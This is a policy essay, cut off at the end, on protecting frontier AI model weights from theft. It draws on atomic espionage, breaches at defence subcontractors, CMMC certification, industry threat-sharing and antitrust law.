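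American codebreakers exposed Klaus Fuchs by reading Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950. Kassimeris and Price describe the serious harm to relations between Britain and the United States. To convince the Americans that Britain was serious about security, Clement Attlee's government introduced positive vetting, which investigates a person's life and associates instead of only searching existing records for damaging information. The prospect of regaining access to American secrets gave Britain a reason to raise its standards that it had lacked during the war, when the Americans simply accepted its assurances.

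### How far the parallel goes

Like the wartime partners, AI companies hold overlapping secrets at many sites, vet their staff to different standards and work under pressure to move fast. They may also overestimate their success at keeping out spies. The Manhattan Project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had prevented the loss of any substantial amount of information (quoted in Aftergood, 2014), but Fuchs had by then been reporting to the Soviets for over two years.

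Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project is a better comparison for an AI company's contractors than for its rivals. Fuchs used British clearance to enter an American laboratory. The nearest equivalent would be a supplier or cloud company whose staff can reach a developer's systems after checks that the developer never sees. A spy at a rival lab such as xAI can take only what that lab has.

Groves could keep Nunn May out of Chicago on a hunch, and his government could refuse to share anything more with its partners. No AI company has that kind of power over a competitor. The wartime partners also wanted one another to succeed, whereas a developer may gain customers when a rival suffers a breach. An AI company can demand better vetting from its suppliers, but it would need a contract, an industry agreement or a law to get the same from its rivals.

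Stealing model weights also takes much less expertise than atomic spying did. About 200,000 people worked on the three countries' atomic projects, and the Joint Committee thought that only a few hundred of them could have given the Russians sweeping and vital information. Greenglass was not a scientist, so he could not supply a formula that a Soviet officer asked him for. A technician with the right access could copy a model without understanding it, and the buyer could run it without four years of industrial construction, given enough chips. But weight files are large, which gives defenders an advantage that the Manhattan Project lacked.

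The atomic case is a closer guide to the theft of training methods, because a skilled employee can carry them in his head and the thief must then make them work. Soviet intelligence got bomb designs and uranium methods from Fuchs, reactor research from Nunn May and confirmation of the design from Hall. Each additional source added something, and the same would probably be true for a state collecting training methods. Strong protection at one AI company would then keep some secrets from the state even if a careless rival lost all of its own.

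## What did breaches of American defence subcontractors show, and did certification help?

American defence companies share their designs with far more partners than the wartime atomic project had. A large company, the prime contractor, wins the contract for an aircraft or missile and pays subcontractors to make parts of it, and they may hire smaller firms in turn. About 200,000 private companies supply the Defense Department, and roughly three-quarters of them are small businesses, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

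A supplier can't make a part without its engineering drawing. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* describes a House hearing in November 2026 at which Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company in Georgia, explained that firms doing specialised work such as heat treatment need technical information. Removing the sensitive details from a drawing would also remove what the firm needs to know. Much of this material is "controlled unclassified information", which the government doesn't classify but requires its holders to protect. It can be stored on the ordinary office network of a firm with a handful of staff.

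For a thief, firms that hold the same drawing are perfect substitutes, unlike AI developers with rival models. Suppose ten firms hold a drawing, and each has an independent 5% chance of having it stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one firm has it stolen is about 40%. If one firm cuts its risk to 1%, the chance falls only to 38%, and if all ten do, it falls to 10%. If the prime contractor had sent the drawing to four firms instead of ten, the chance would be 19% even if no firm improved its security.

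### What intruders took from suppliers

In June 2018 the Washington Post reported that hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into a company that did research for the US Navy's undersea warfare centre. They took 614 gigabytes of data that January and February. The files included material on Sea Dragon, a secret project to put a supersonic anti-ship missile on submarines, along with signals and sensor data and a Navy electronic warfare library. Officials did not name the company or explain how the hackers got in. The company had kept the data on an unclassified network, although officials told the Post that the files were highly sensitive when combined.

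More is known about how intruders got into an Australian aerospace firm with about 50 employees in July 2016. Mitchell Clarke, of Australia's signals intelligence agency, described the case at a conference in 2017. The firm's computers were run by one person, who had been in the job for nine months. The intruders used a flaw in the firm's helpdesk website that had gone unrepaired for a year. Clarke's team also found internet-facing services that still had default passwords such as "admin" and "guest". The intruders stayed until November and took about 30 gigabytes, including restricted data on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, a guided bomb kit and several Australian naval vessels. The government did not publicly identify them.

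In 2014, the US Senate Armed Services Committee investigated companies that move troops and equipment for the military's Transportation Command. It counted at least 20 successful intrusions by advanced persistent threats in the year from June 2012 and attributed all of them to China. The command had known about only two. Some companies had not reported intrusions, and government agencies that knew about others had not told the command.

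Large contractors lose designs too. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military data from Boeing and other companies. The hackers stole files on the C-17 transport aircraft from Boeing, which built it, and claimed to have taken 630,000 of them. Small suppliers were an easier route to some secrets but not the only one.

As in the atomic project, a weak partner could lose only what it held. The Navy's contractor held much of the information about one project, while a 50-person firm held only a small share of the information about the F-35. An AI developer's suppliers also differ in how much they hold. A recruitment agency might know a few employees' names, but a cloud company that runs the finished model must hold all of its weights.

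### Rules that suppliers checked for themselves

The Defense Department responded by writing security requirements into its contracts. One clause, DFARS 7012, requires any company that handles controlled information to protect it, report breaches, and put the same clause into contracts with subcontractors who will receive the information. This last duty is called flow-down. The protections come from SP 800-171, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) document that lists 110 requirements. They include limiting who can open a file, keeping logs, and making staff prove their identity in two ways when they log in.

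At first the department mostly took companies' word that they complied. According to GAO, its Inspector General audited a small sample of contractors in 2019 and found that they did not consistently meet the requirements. The failures included weak passwords and missing two-step logins.

From late 2020 many contractors also had to give the department a score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the worst possible score is −203. The scores contractors report can be far too high. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in 2021. A consultant it had hired told it the next year that the true score was −142, but it did not correct its report until 2023, after investigators had sent it a subpoena. GovCIO Media & Research's *Where the Pentagon’s CMMC Overhaul Could Go Next*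 quotes a critic of the department's recent changes who says that government assessors often found scores 100 or 150 points below what the contractor had claimed. That is one person's account, so it does not establish how common such gaps are.

Competition for contracts makes the problem worse. Suppose two firms bid for a job that costs $1 million, and proper security adds $100,000. A firm that falsely claims to have that security can bid $1 million and win. A buyer who relies on self-assessment and picks the lowest price will then tend to send its drawings to the less secure firm.

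The main legal threat to such a firm is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times what it lost to a false claim, plus penalties, and rewards insiders who report one. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a larger case, a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and a sister company that the Justice Department announced in November 2026. The government accused them of storing protected documents with an unsuitable cloud provider, lacking written security plans and submitting inaccurate assessments, but did not allege that anyone had broken in.

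This is an advantage over ordinary liability for a breach, because a careless company can face a penalty before a spy gets in. But the alleged conduct at ILC began in January 2018 and lasted almost seven years. If cheating saves a firm $100,000 a year and getting caught costs $2 million, cheating pays as long as the yearly chance of getting caught is below 5%.

### Three levels of certification

In 2020 the US Department of Defense set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which was meant to check companies before they won a contract. It mostly required companies to prove that they met existing security requirements, rather than adding new ones.

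| Level | Information the company handles | What it must meet | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 basic requirements | The company itself, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | The 110 requirements | An accredited outside firm every three years, or the company itself if the information is not defence-related |
| 3 | Controlled information that is critical | The 110 requirements and 24 more | A Defense Department assessment centre, every three years |

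At every level, a company must also confirm each year that it still complies. NIST wrote the extra Level 3 requirements to counter advanced persistent threats. Most firms that handle controlled information would stop at Level 2, so even if they complied fully, they would lack the protections designed for groups like the one that stole from the Navy's contractor. Level 2 would still have helped the Australian firm, where intruders exploited basic security mistakes.

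The program took a long time to reach contracts.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The department applies the 110 requirements to contractors |
| End of 2017 | Deadline for contractors to meet them |
| 2019 | The Inspector General finds that contractors do not consistently comply |
| 2020 | The department launches the first version of CMMC |
| 2021 | It reviews the program after about 750 public comments and announces a simpler version |
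| October 2024 | It publishes the final program rule |
| November 2025 | The contract rule takes effect, and phase one begins with self-assessments |
| July 2026 | The department suspends phase two, which would have brought in outside assessors that November |

Caution took up only part of the ten years. The first version of the certification programme had five levels and worried small firms in particular, mainly because of the price of outside assessments. The final rule, Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), came almost three years after the department announced a simpler version.

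### Why the department stopped

On 13 July 2026, the department, which now calls itself the War Department, suspended phase two and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses (War Department, 2026) and said there were too few assessors to do the work by November. DefenseScoop reported that government research had suggested the policy would drive many companies out of defence work.

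The cost complaint looks justified for the smallest firms. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. At the November hearing, the head of a five-person company said he had been quoted just under $200,000, or almost $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix whatever was needed to pass. A firm with 1,000 employees could spend ten times as much and pay about $2,000 per employee.

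There were also too few assessors. GAO counted 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025. The 2024 rule estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. If the assessors worked in teams of three and each team finished 25 assessments a year, they would complete about 5,300 a year and need more than 14 years to assess every company. Because a certificate lasts three years, the program would need roughly five times as many assessors to keep up. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for this risk. Waivers were available, but GAO thought frequent use could undermine the program's purpose.

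Davies also argued that the program measured the wrong thing, telling a conference in September that "compliance doesn't equal security" (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). A check every three years misses what happens in between, and the program had nothing on protecting production-line machines. Both criticisms are fair, but neither explains why self-assessment would do better. A company that checks itself leaves the same gaps and is more tempted to be generous.

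Most of the rules stayed in force during the suspension. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers were to remove the requirement for outside assessment but keep self-assessments and the underlying security duties. The government will also carry out selected assessments of its own, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60 Day Review* (2026), a law firm's summary. The department had asked for comments on making better use of self-attestation, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small firms within the federal government. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, as Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports.

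One of its conclusions, according to a witness at the November hearing, was that clearer marking of controlled information would do most to reduce the number of companies that face these costs. Officials mark documents inconsistently, so a supplier may have to protect a whole package because one page is sensitive. Witnesses also proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use a drawing without storing it, although Giddens pointed out that a machine shop still needs some drawings on paper.

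Large contractors may keep requiring subcontractors to get certified even though the government has paused Phase 2 of CMMC. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) summarises a summer 2026 survey in which 78% of companies were already certified at Level 2 or still working towards it. Only 23% of prime contractors were relaxing their demands on subcontractors, and another 40% had not decided. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells assessments, and companies that had given up may have been less likely to answer. The 78% also includes firms still working towards certification, so it doesn't show how many have passed.

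### Did thefts fall, or move?

Certification has not had a fair test. The department suspended compulsory outside assessment four months before it was due to begin, when self-assessments under the contract rule had been in force for only eight months. Spies often go unnoticed for several months, so many intrusions from that period would not have been discovered. GAO's 2026 review assessed how well the department had planned the program, not whether it reduced theft.

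Comparing companies that certified early with those that didn't would not show whether certification helped, because early volunteers probably already took security more seriously. They may also detect more intrusions, which would make certification look harmful. Phase two could have provided a better comparison, since its requirements would have reached similar companies at different times as their contracts came up. To test for displacement, researchers would also have needed figures for uncertified firms holding the same drawings, because a spy who wanted a particular drawing would have good reason to try those firms next.

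A rule that makes companies report more would also raise the number of recorded breaches, and the Senate's findings on transport contractors suggest the rise could be large.

### Extending the rules to AI suppliers

Congress has started to apply this approach to AI. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* summarises the defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1512 calls for a security policy covering the department's own AI systems, including the risks of poisoned data and unauthorised access. Section 1513 directs the department to develop physical and cyber security requirements for the AI systems it buys from suppliers. The act directs the department to build on existing frameworks such as CMMC, so that program's problems are directly relevant to the new requirements.

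The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, takes up the reporting half of the older contract clause. Companies that supply frontier models to the department would have to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline would apply to foreign attempts to obtain a developer's secrets through insiders, and to break-ins at its suppliers that could affect the military's systems. A developer would have seven days to report a serious security flaw or a worrying new model ability that it had not previously disclosed.

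The reporting duty covers any model the company develops or hosts, not just the ones it sells to the military, so it would include unreleased models, which are the most valuable to steal. Reports would go to the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, among others, under procedures to protect the details. If several developers had military contracts, the government could compare attacks on them without publishing anything that would help an attacker choose a target. But the reporting section sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply even if a state stole its best model, as long as it reported the theft promptly.

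Contracts also give the government less power over AI companies than over machine shops. A small supplier may get most of its income from defence work, while a developer with millions of paying customers could give up a military contract and stay in business. A developer that sells nothing to the department would be outside the rule.

On the other hand, the shortage of assessors should be much easier to solve. There are perhaps five to ten frontier developers instead of 77,000 companies, so a few expert teams could test them all every year, and the government could employ the teams itself, as it does at Level 3. The developers' suppliers are harder to deal with. Flow-down would have to cover every cloud company that holds the weights and every contractor whose staff can access them, but not caterers or advertising agencies. A developer can keep that list short by giving fewer outsiders access,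 just as a prime contractor can send out fewer drawings.

A three-year certificate would suit AI badly. Free models have recently caught up with the best closed ones within months, so a developer might replace its most valuable model several times before the next inspection. If an AI rule took as long as CMMC, it would arrive after many generations of models. Waiting for a complete system of levels and accredited assessors would also waste years in which the government could be testing the few companies that matter.

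Other work at the Pentagon could shorten the process. In October 2026 it ordered a study of how commercial AI companies get approval to work on classified networks, including whether one approval could serve several military organisations, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. But approval of a model copy running on a government network would be little evidence that the copies on the developer's own servers are secure, and a thief could take one of those instead.

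As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not finished its defence bill for the next fiscal year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House and Senate versions will expire if the bill does not become law before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. S. 4656 would also lapse then, though its supporters could reintroduce it under the Democratic majorities that take over that day.

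## Which defences gain most from being shared?

The rules for defence suppliers make each firm strengthen its own systems, because one firm's protections don't keep attackers out of another. But a company that learns how a state's hackers get in can warn its rivals, who then don't have to find out for themselves.

### Locks and alarms

Among developers with similar models, prevention (keeping intruders out) follows something close to the minimum rule, under which the group is only as secure as its weakest member. Detection (finding intruders) can follow the maximum rule, under which the best defender's work protects everyone, but only if the state uses the same method against several developers, the company that spots it tells the others, and the others act in time.

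Suppose a state tries one new method on five developers. Developer A has a 60% chance of spotting it, and each of the others has a 10% chance. If all five share what they detect, the chance that at least one spots the method and the rest learn of it is 1 − (0.4 × 0.9⁴), or about 74%. Raising A's chance of detection by ten percentage points would increase this to 80%, and raising one of the others' by ten points would increase it to 77%. Spending on detection may therefore help most at the company that is already best at it, although ten points probably cost more there. Spending on prevention usually helps most at the worst-protected company.

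Developers neglect prevention and detection for different reasons. A developer that is already slightly harder to steal from than its rivals gains little from stronger prevention. A developer that detects an attack pays for the discovery while others benefit, and warning them may mean admitting that it was breached. Suppose a warning would cut each of four rivals' risk of a $500 million loss by five percentage points, but cost the sender $30 million in lost customers. The warning would be worth $100 million to the rivals together and nothing to the sender, which would have a good commercial reason to keep quiet.

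### Why companies hold back

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two companies that can share what they learn about security. When one shares, part of its spending also protects the other.

Suppose a breach would cost each company $100 million, and $*z* million of protection reduces the chance of a breach to 1/(1 + *z*). Without sharing, each company spends $9 million and faces a 10% risk, so its expected cost is $19 million. If both share half of what they learn, each needs to spend only $6 million, because the other's spending provides the remaining $3 million of protection. Each still faces a 10% risk, so its expected cost falls to $16 million.

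The table shows expected costs when each company sees how much the other will share before it sets its budget.

| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A shares half | A $16 million, B $16 million | A $19 million, B $14.5 million |
| A shares nothing | A $14.5 million, B $19 million | A $19 million, B $19 million |

Sharing is free in this model, but A can still gain by withholding. Without A's help, B has to spend $9 million instead of $6 million, and half of that benefits A. Gordon and colleagues conclude that companies left to choose will share nothing.

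One proposal is to charge each member for the others' actual losses and refund a fixed amount. That would work badly for stolen weights, because the victim may never notice the theft and much of the harm falls on outsiders. A club could instead stop sending warnings to members that contribute nothing. In the example, being cut off would cost a company $3 million, twice what it could gain by withholding. But the club would have to detect the withholding, and a member that is hiding something looks the same as one that has found nothing.

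In the example, the risk of a breach stays at 10% even when both companies share, so they save money but the public is no safer. The result is better if an intruder has to get past both a company's own defences and defences based on what it has learned from the other. In a version of the model with that feature and the same potential loss, sharing half their information cuts the risk from 10% to about 5.5%, even though each company halves its own spending. In another of the paper's examples, the risk rises slightly because the company cuts its spending by more than the shared information makes up for.

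The model also assumes that neither company gains or loses when the other suffers a breach. But frontier developers compete for customers, and a state may choose between them. A developer that warns its rivals makes them harder to steal from, so it may become the easiest target itself. Frontier developers therefore have more reason to stay silent than the companies in the model.

### How well warnings have worked

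FireEye's announcement of the SolarWinds intrusion in 2020 is a clear case of detection following the maximum rule, because one company's discovery alerted the others. Companies usually have less reason to disclose an intrusion than FireEye, which sold security. Since 1998 the American government has encouraged industries to set up centres for sharing information about attacks, but in a 2002 survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, about 48% of respondents told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% told one of these centres. That survey is old, but the Senate's 2014 investigation also found military transport contractors that had not reported intrusions.

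Firms also sell warnings as lists of "indicators", such as internet addresses and files that hackers have used. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A Different Cup of TI?*, compared the lists of two leading vendors. For 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the lists overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When an indicator was on both lists, one vendor had added it about a month after the other.

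Low overlap between two vendors' lists of indicators suggests that pooling them would help, because each vendor sees things the other misses. It also suggests that both miss a great deal. If each vendor listed 1,000 indicators at random and 30 appeared on both lists, there would be about 33,000 in total, and the two lists together would cover about 6% of them. The true total may be far lower, because vendors have different customers and so don't sample at random. Still, if a group used different addresses and files for each victim, one victim's warning would be much less useful to the next.

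Limits on outgoing data are worth more to a developer whose rivals share what they find, because a rival's warning could still save the weights if they are leaving slowly. Mandiant's median espionage case went unnoticed for 122 days, so a state that attacked every developer at once could be inside all of them for months before anyone raised the alarm. If the weights left at 10 gigabytes a day, more than a third of a two-terabyte file would still be inside on day 122.

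### When members cannot act

Once a warning has been shared, the weakest developer again matters most, because a warning protects only the companies that act on it. Suppose a warning reaches five developers, four of which have a 90% chance of closing the gap in time and one of which has a 50% chance. The chance that all five close it is about 33%. Raising the first four to 100% would increase that to 50%, while raising the fifth to 90% would increase it to 59%.

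Small firms with few technical staff, such as the Australian aerospace company, often struggle to repair known flaws. Large organisations with firm deadlines also fall behind. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to have used, and federal agencies must repair them by set dates. A security executive quoted in CPO Magazine says audits keep finding flaws that are still open after those dates.

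Frontier developers have far more engineers than a 50-person supplier, so they are more likely to fall behind on security because repairs would interrupt research than because they lack staff. Some accounts of OpenAI's security suggest this.

### What AI developers share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by leading AI companies. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, listed in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

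- Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and corrupted training data.
- Threats, meaning attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they try to get in, and technical indicators.
- Dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking.

Information about threats is most relevant to the theft of weights, but the results the Frontier Model Forum has described mostly concern misuse of models. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance on dangerous biological and hacking requests. It did not give the number of warnings or an example of one that stopped an attack. The full agreement isn't public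 either, as a commenter pointed out in an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. In an issue brief that May, the Forum itself called for clearer protections and incentives for sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft are useful members because they run data centres for other companies and can spot attacks on their customers. xAI, whose best model scores about the same as Google's and Meta's on Epoch's index, is not a member, and neither is any Chinese developer. In February, the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

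Admitting more companies would protect the weaker ones but also give spies more places to read the warnings. If a state had an independent 5% chance of being inside each member's network, it would have a 26% chance of being able to read warnings sent to six members, and a 46% chance with 12 members. It could then change its methods as soon as anyone spotted them. Sending each member only what it needs to check its own systems would reduce that risk.

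Shared detection is better suited to distillation than to theft. Someone distilling a model needs many accounts and a huge number of requests, so a pattern that one company recognises may soon appear at another. Reporting a suspicious customer is also less embarrassing than admitting a break-in. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, crediting Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing detection methods through the Forum to combat Chinese distillation. American agencies were still warning about such copying in September, but this doesn't show that the effort failed, because some of the copying may have happened before April.

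### The government's clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, checks that they are real, and organises repairs. AI companies and operators of essential services take part voluntarily.

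The clearinghouse opened on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Officials said it would use closed frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws (CyberScoop, *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, 2026). Anyone can report a flaw, anonymously if they wish, through a website run with Carnegie Mellon University (Mondaq, *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, 2026). The site then publishes the flaw with a suggested repair. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank reports, but gave no figures.

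| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | March 2025 | July 2026 |
| What participants share | Flaws in AI models, attacks on them, dangerous abilities | Flaws in software of all kinds |
| Who takes part | Six companies, as of June 2026 | Federal agencies and companies that the White House declined to name at the launch |
| Duty to share | None | None |

The order's clause on the clearinghouse covers software flaws and does not mention attacks on AI developers, so a developer that found spies in its network would still have to decide whom to tell. Gold Eagle could still protect weights indirectly, because developers use much of the same software as banks and power companies, and a vendor's patch protects every customer that installs it.

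The White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse may save companies money more than it improves their security. A White House official told reporters that it would keep companies from wasting resources scanning for the same flaws (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). That resembles the version of Gordon and colleagues' model in which sharing makes the same protection cheaper.

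Installing repairs is probably the bottleneck. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to fix first. The security executive in CPO Magazine argued that coordination does not supply the engineers needed to install the repairs, and wanted the government to fund that work too. Organisations that are slowest to repair published flaws could even end up worse off, because attackers can read about the flaws too.

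Companies also need to trust the clearinghouse with what they find. Two weeks after the launch, the government had not explained how companies could join, how it would protect what they submitted, or how it would set priorities, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

The day after Trump's AI order, Senator Mark Warner told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a purely voluntary scheme would put the banking system and national security at risk. Bessent replied that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety, as FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports. Economic theory supports Warner's view, since companies tend to keep quiet about breaches when reporting is voluntary. But a duty to report is hard to enforce when only the victim knows about the break-in. The duty would work better if employees who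 exposed a concealed breach could collect a reward, as they can under the False Claims Act.

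## How far can rival developers cooperate on security under antitrust law?

Gold Eagle is a government scheme, but most of the cooperation that the weakest-link argument supports would be between competitors, and American antitrust law limits what they can agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company acting alone, so a developer can strengthen its own security, publish its tools or drop a careless supplier without breaching it.

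Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without considering their possible benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. A business harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times its loss. If six developers illegally shut out a rival and cost it $200 million in profits, they would owe it $600 million, and it could collect the whole sum from any one of them.

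Three measures reduce this risk for security work.

- A 2014 policy statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, says that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise concerns. It does not bind courts or stop private lawsuits.
- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat, defensive measures or help against a threat.
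- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later widened, guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures. If the partners notify both agencies, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, which would be $200 million in the example.

At the start of December 2026, the 2015 Act was due to expire on 11 December. Congress originally passed it for ten years, let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and has since renewed it for short periods. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the latest renewal. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If the Act lapsed, warning a rival would not become illegal, but companies would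 have to rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement, which has no expiry date.

### From warnings to payments

The table lists forms of cooperation from mildest to strongest. Courts have not yet ruled on security agreements between AI developers, so the table gives likely outcomes based on the statutes and older cases.

| Form of cooperation | Sherman Act | 2014 statement | 2015 Act | 1984 research act |
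|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning rivals about threats | Rule of reason, low risk | Covers technical warnings | Exempt if the threat is to computer systems | Little need for it |
| Joint security research | Rule of reason, low risk | Covers only technical information | Covers help against a cyber threat, not research in general | Protects a venture that notifies the agencies |
| A common standard | Rule of reason, more risk if it shuts out rivals | Does not cover it | Covers sharing defensive measures, not imposing them | Protects an open standards body but not its members |
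| Mutual audits | Rule of reason, more risk if rivals learn business plans | Covers technical findings | Covers findings about specific threats and flaws | May cover testing in a joint research venture |
| Paying for a rival's security | Rule of reason, more risk if the payment has conditions | Does not cover it | May cover help against a specific threat | Covers jointly developed tools, not gifts |
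| Refusing to deal with a developer below standard | May be illegal whatever the reason | Does not cover it | Does not protect boycotts | Does not cover it |

Cooperation carries more legal risk the more it pressures the weakest developer to improve its security. Sharing warnings and doing joint research are fairly safe, but they mainly help a company that already wants to protect itself.

A warning about hackers trying to copy weights fits the 2015 Act well, because they are attacking a computer system. Distillation fits less well, because someone who asks a model millions of questions through an account may never break into anything, and the Act does not count conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms as a cyber threat. The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of a bill to fill this gap, says Anthropic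 caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a company looking at one account at a time could easily miss the pattern. The use of false identities may bring such a campaign within the 2015 Act, but a cautious lawyer could not be sure that it does.

If three companies share a list of suspicious accounts and each decides for itself whom to block, they have only exchanged information. Agreeing to block everyone on the list is legally much riskier because it is an agreement to refuse customers.

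A common standard can improve security and still harm competition. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. A jury awarded a plastic-conduit maker $3.8 million, tripled under the antitrust laws, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 1988. A standard that required every developer to employ 200 security staff could shut out a small company that was equally secure with 40. A standard based on results, such as how far a skilled team of testers gets in a month, would be easier to defend.

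Government involvement can help in setting a standard, because officials have no product to favour. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a House bill from October 2026 that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with AI companies to write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation. The bill sets no deadline for the standards.

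If developers audited each other's security, an engineer from one could learn which unreleased models another had, how many chips those models used and when they were due to launch. Competitors who know such things can adjust their own plans without making an explicit agreement. An outside auditor could instead inspect every developer and tell the others only whether each had passed. This would also keep attackers from ranking the companies, so there are both legal and security reasons to prefer this design.

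Paying for a weaker rival's security usually helps competition, since it makes the rival stronger. In the earlier example, company A could profitably pay company B to raise its protection, but A would have to know B's costs to set the price, and antitrust enforcers watch for exchanges of cost information between rivals. An independently managed fund could collect the figures instead. Attaching conditions to the payment is a bigger problem. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a drug company may break the law by paying a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its drug. A payment that helped a rival guard its weights but also required it to postpone a model could look much the same.

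### Why refusing to deal is dangerous

An agreement among the main cloud companies not to host any developer below SL3 might work better than any warning, because a developer without computers can't train or sell its models. It would also resemble a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to do business with someone.

Two old cases show why good intentions might not make such an agreement legal. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They said they were fighting theft, but the Supreme Court ruled against them in 1941, saying that even if copying were unlawful, that would not justify a private group in policing it. In 1961 the court considered a case about a gas industry association that tested burners for safety. A manufacturer complained that the tests were not objective, that some of its competitors took part in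 them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners that failed. The court held that these claims, if true, described a violation of the Sherman Act.

Later law is less strict. In 1985 the Supreme Court considered a case in which office-supply shops that bought goods together had expelled a member. It held that courts should not automatically condemn an expulsion unless the group has market power or controls something its rivals need to compete. A small group of developers could therefore probably stop sending warnings to a member that never contributed. An agreement among the largest cloud companies would be much riskier, because many developers need their computers.

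Each cloud company could still decide by itself not to host a developer that had failed an independent test, provided that it had not agreed with its competitors to do so and was not using the refusal to protect a monopoly. But a cloud company that acted alone might lose the customer to a less demanding competitor, which would recreate the weakest-link problem among cloud companies.

### What the CATS Act would protect

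The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or CATS Act, would create an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it as S. 5105 on 23 July 2026. The matching House bill, H.R. 9914 (U.S. House, 2026), has nine sponsors from both parties.

The exemption covers AI risks including theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, AI help with weapons, and loss of human control over an AI system. The exemption has separate clauses for sharing and for agreements to hold AI back.

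| | Sharing information or assistance | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Warnings, software, hardware, data and staff | Limits on training, testing, release or use |
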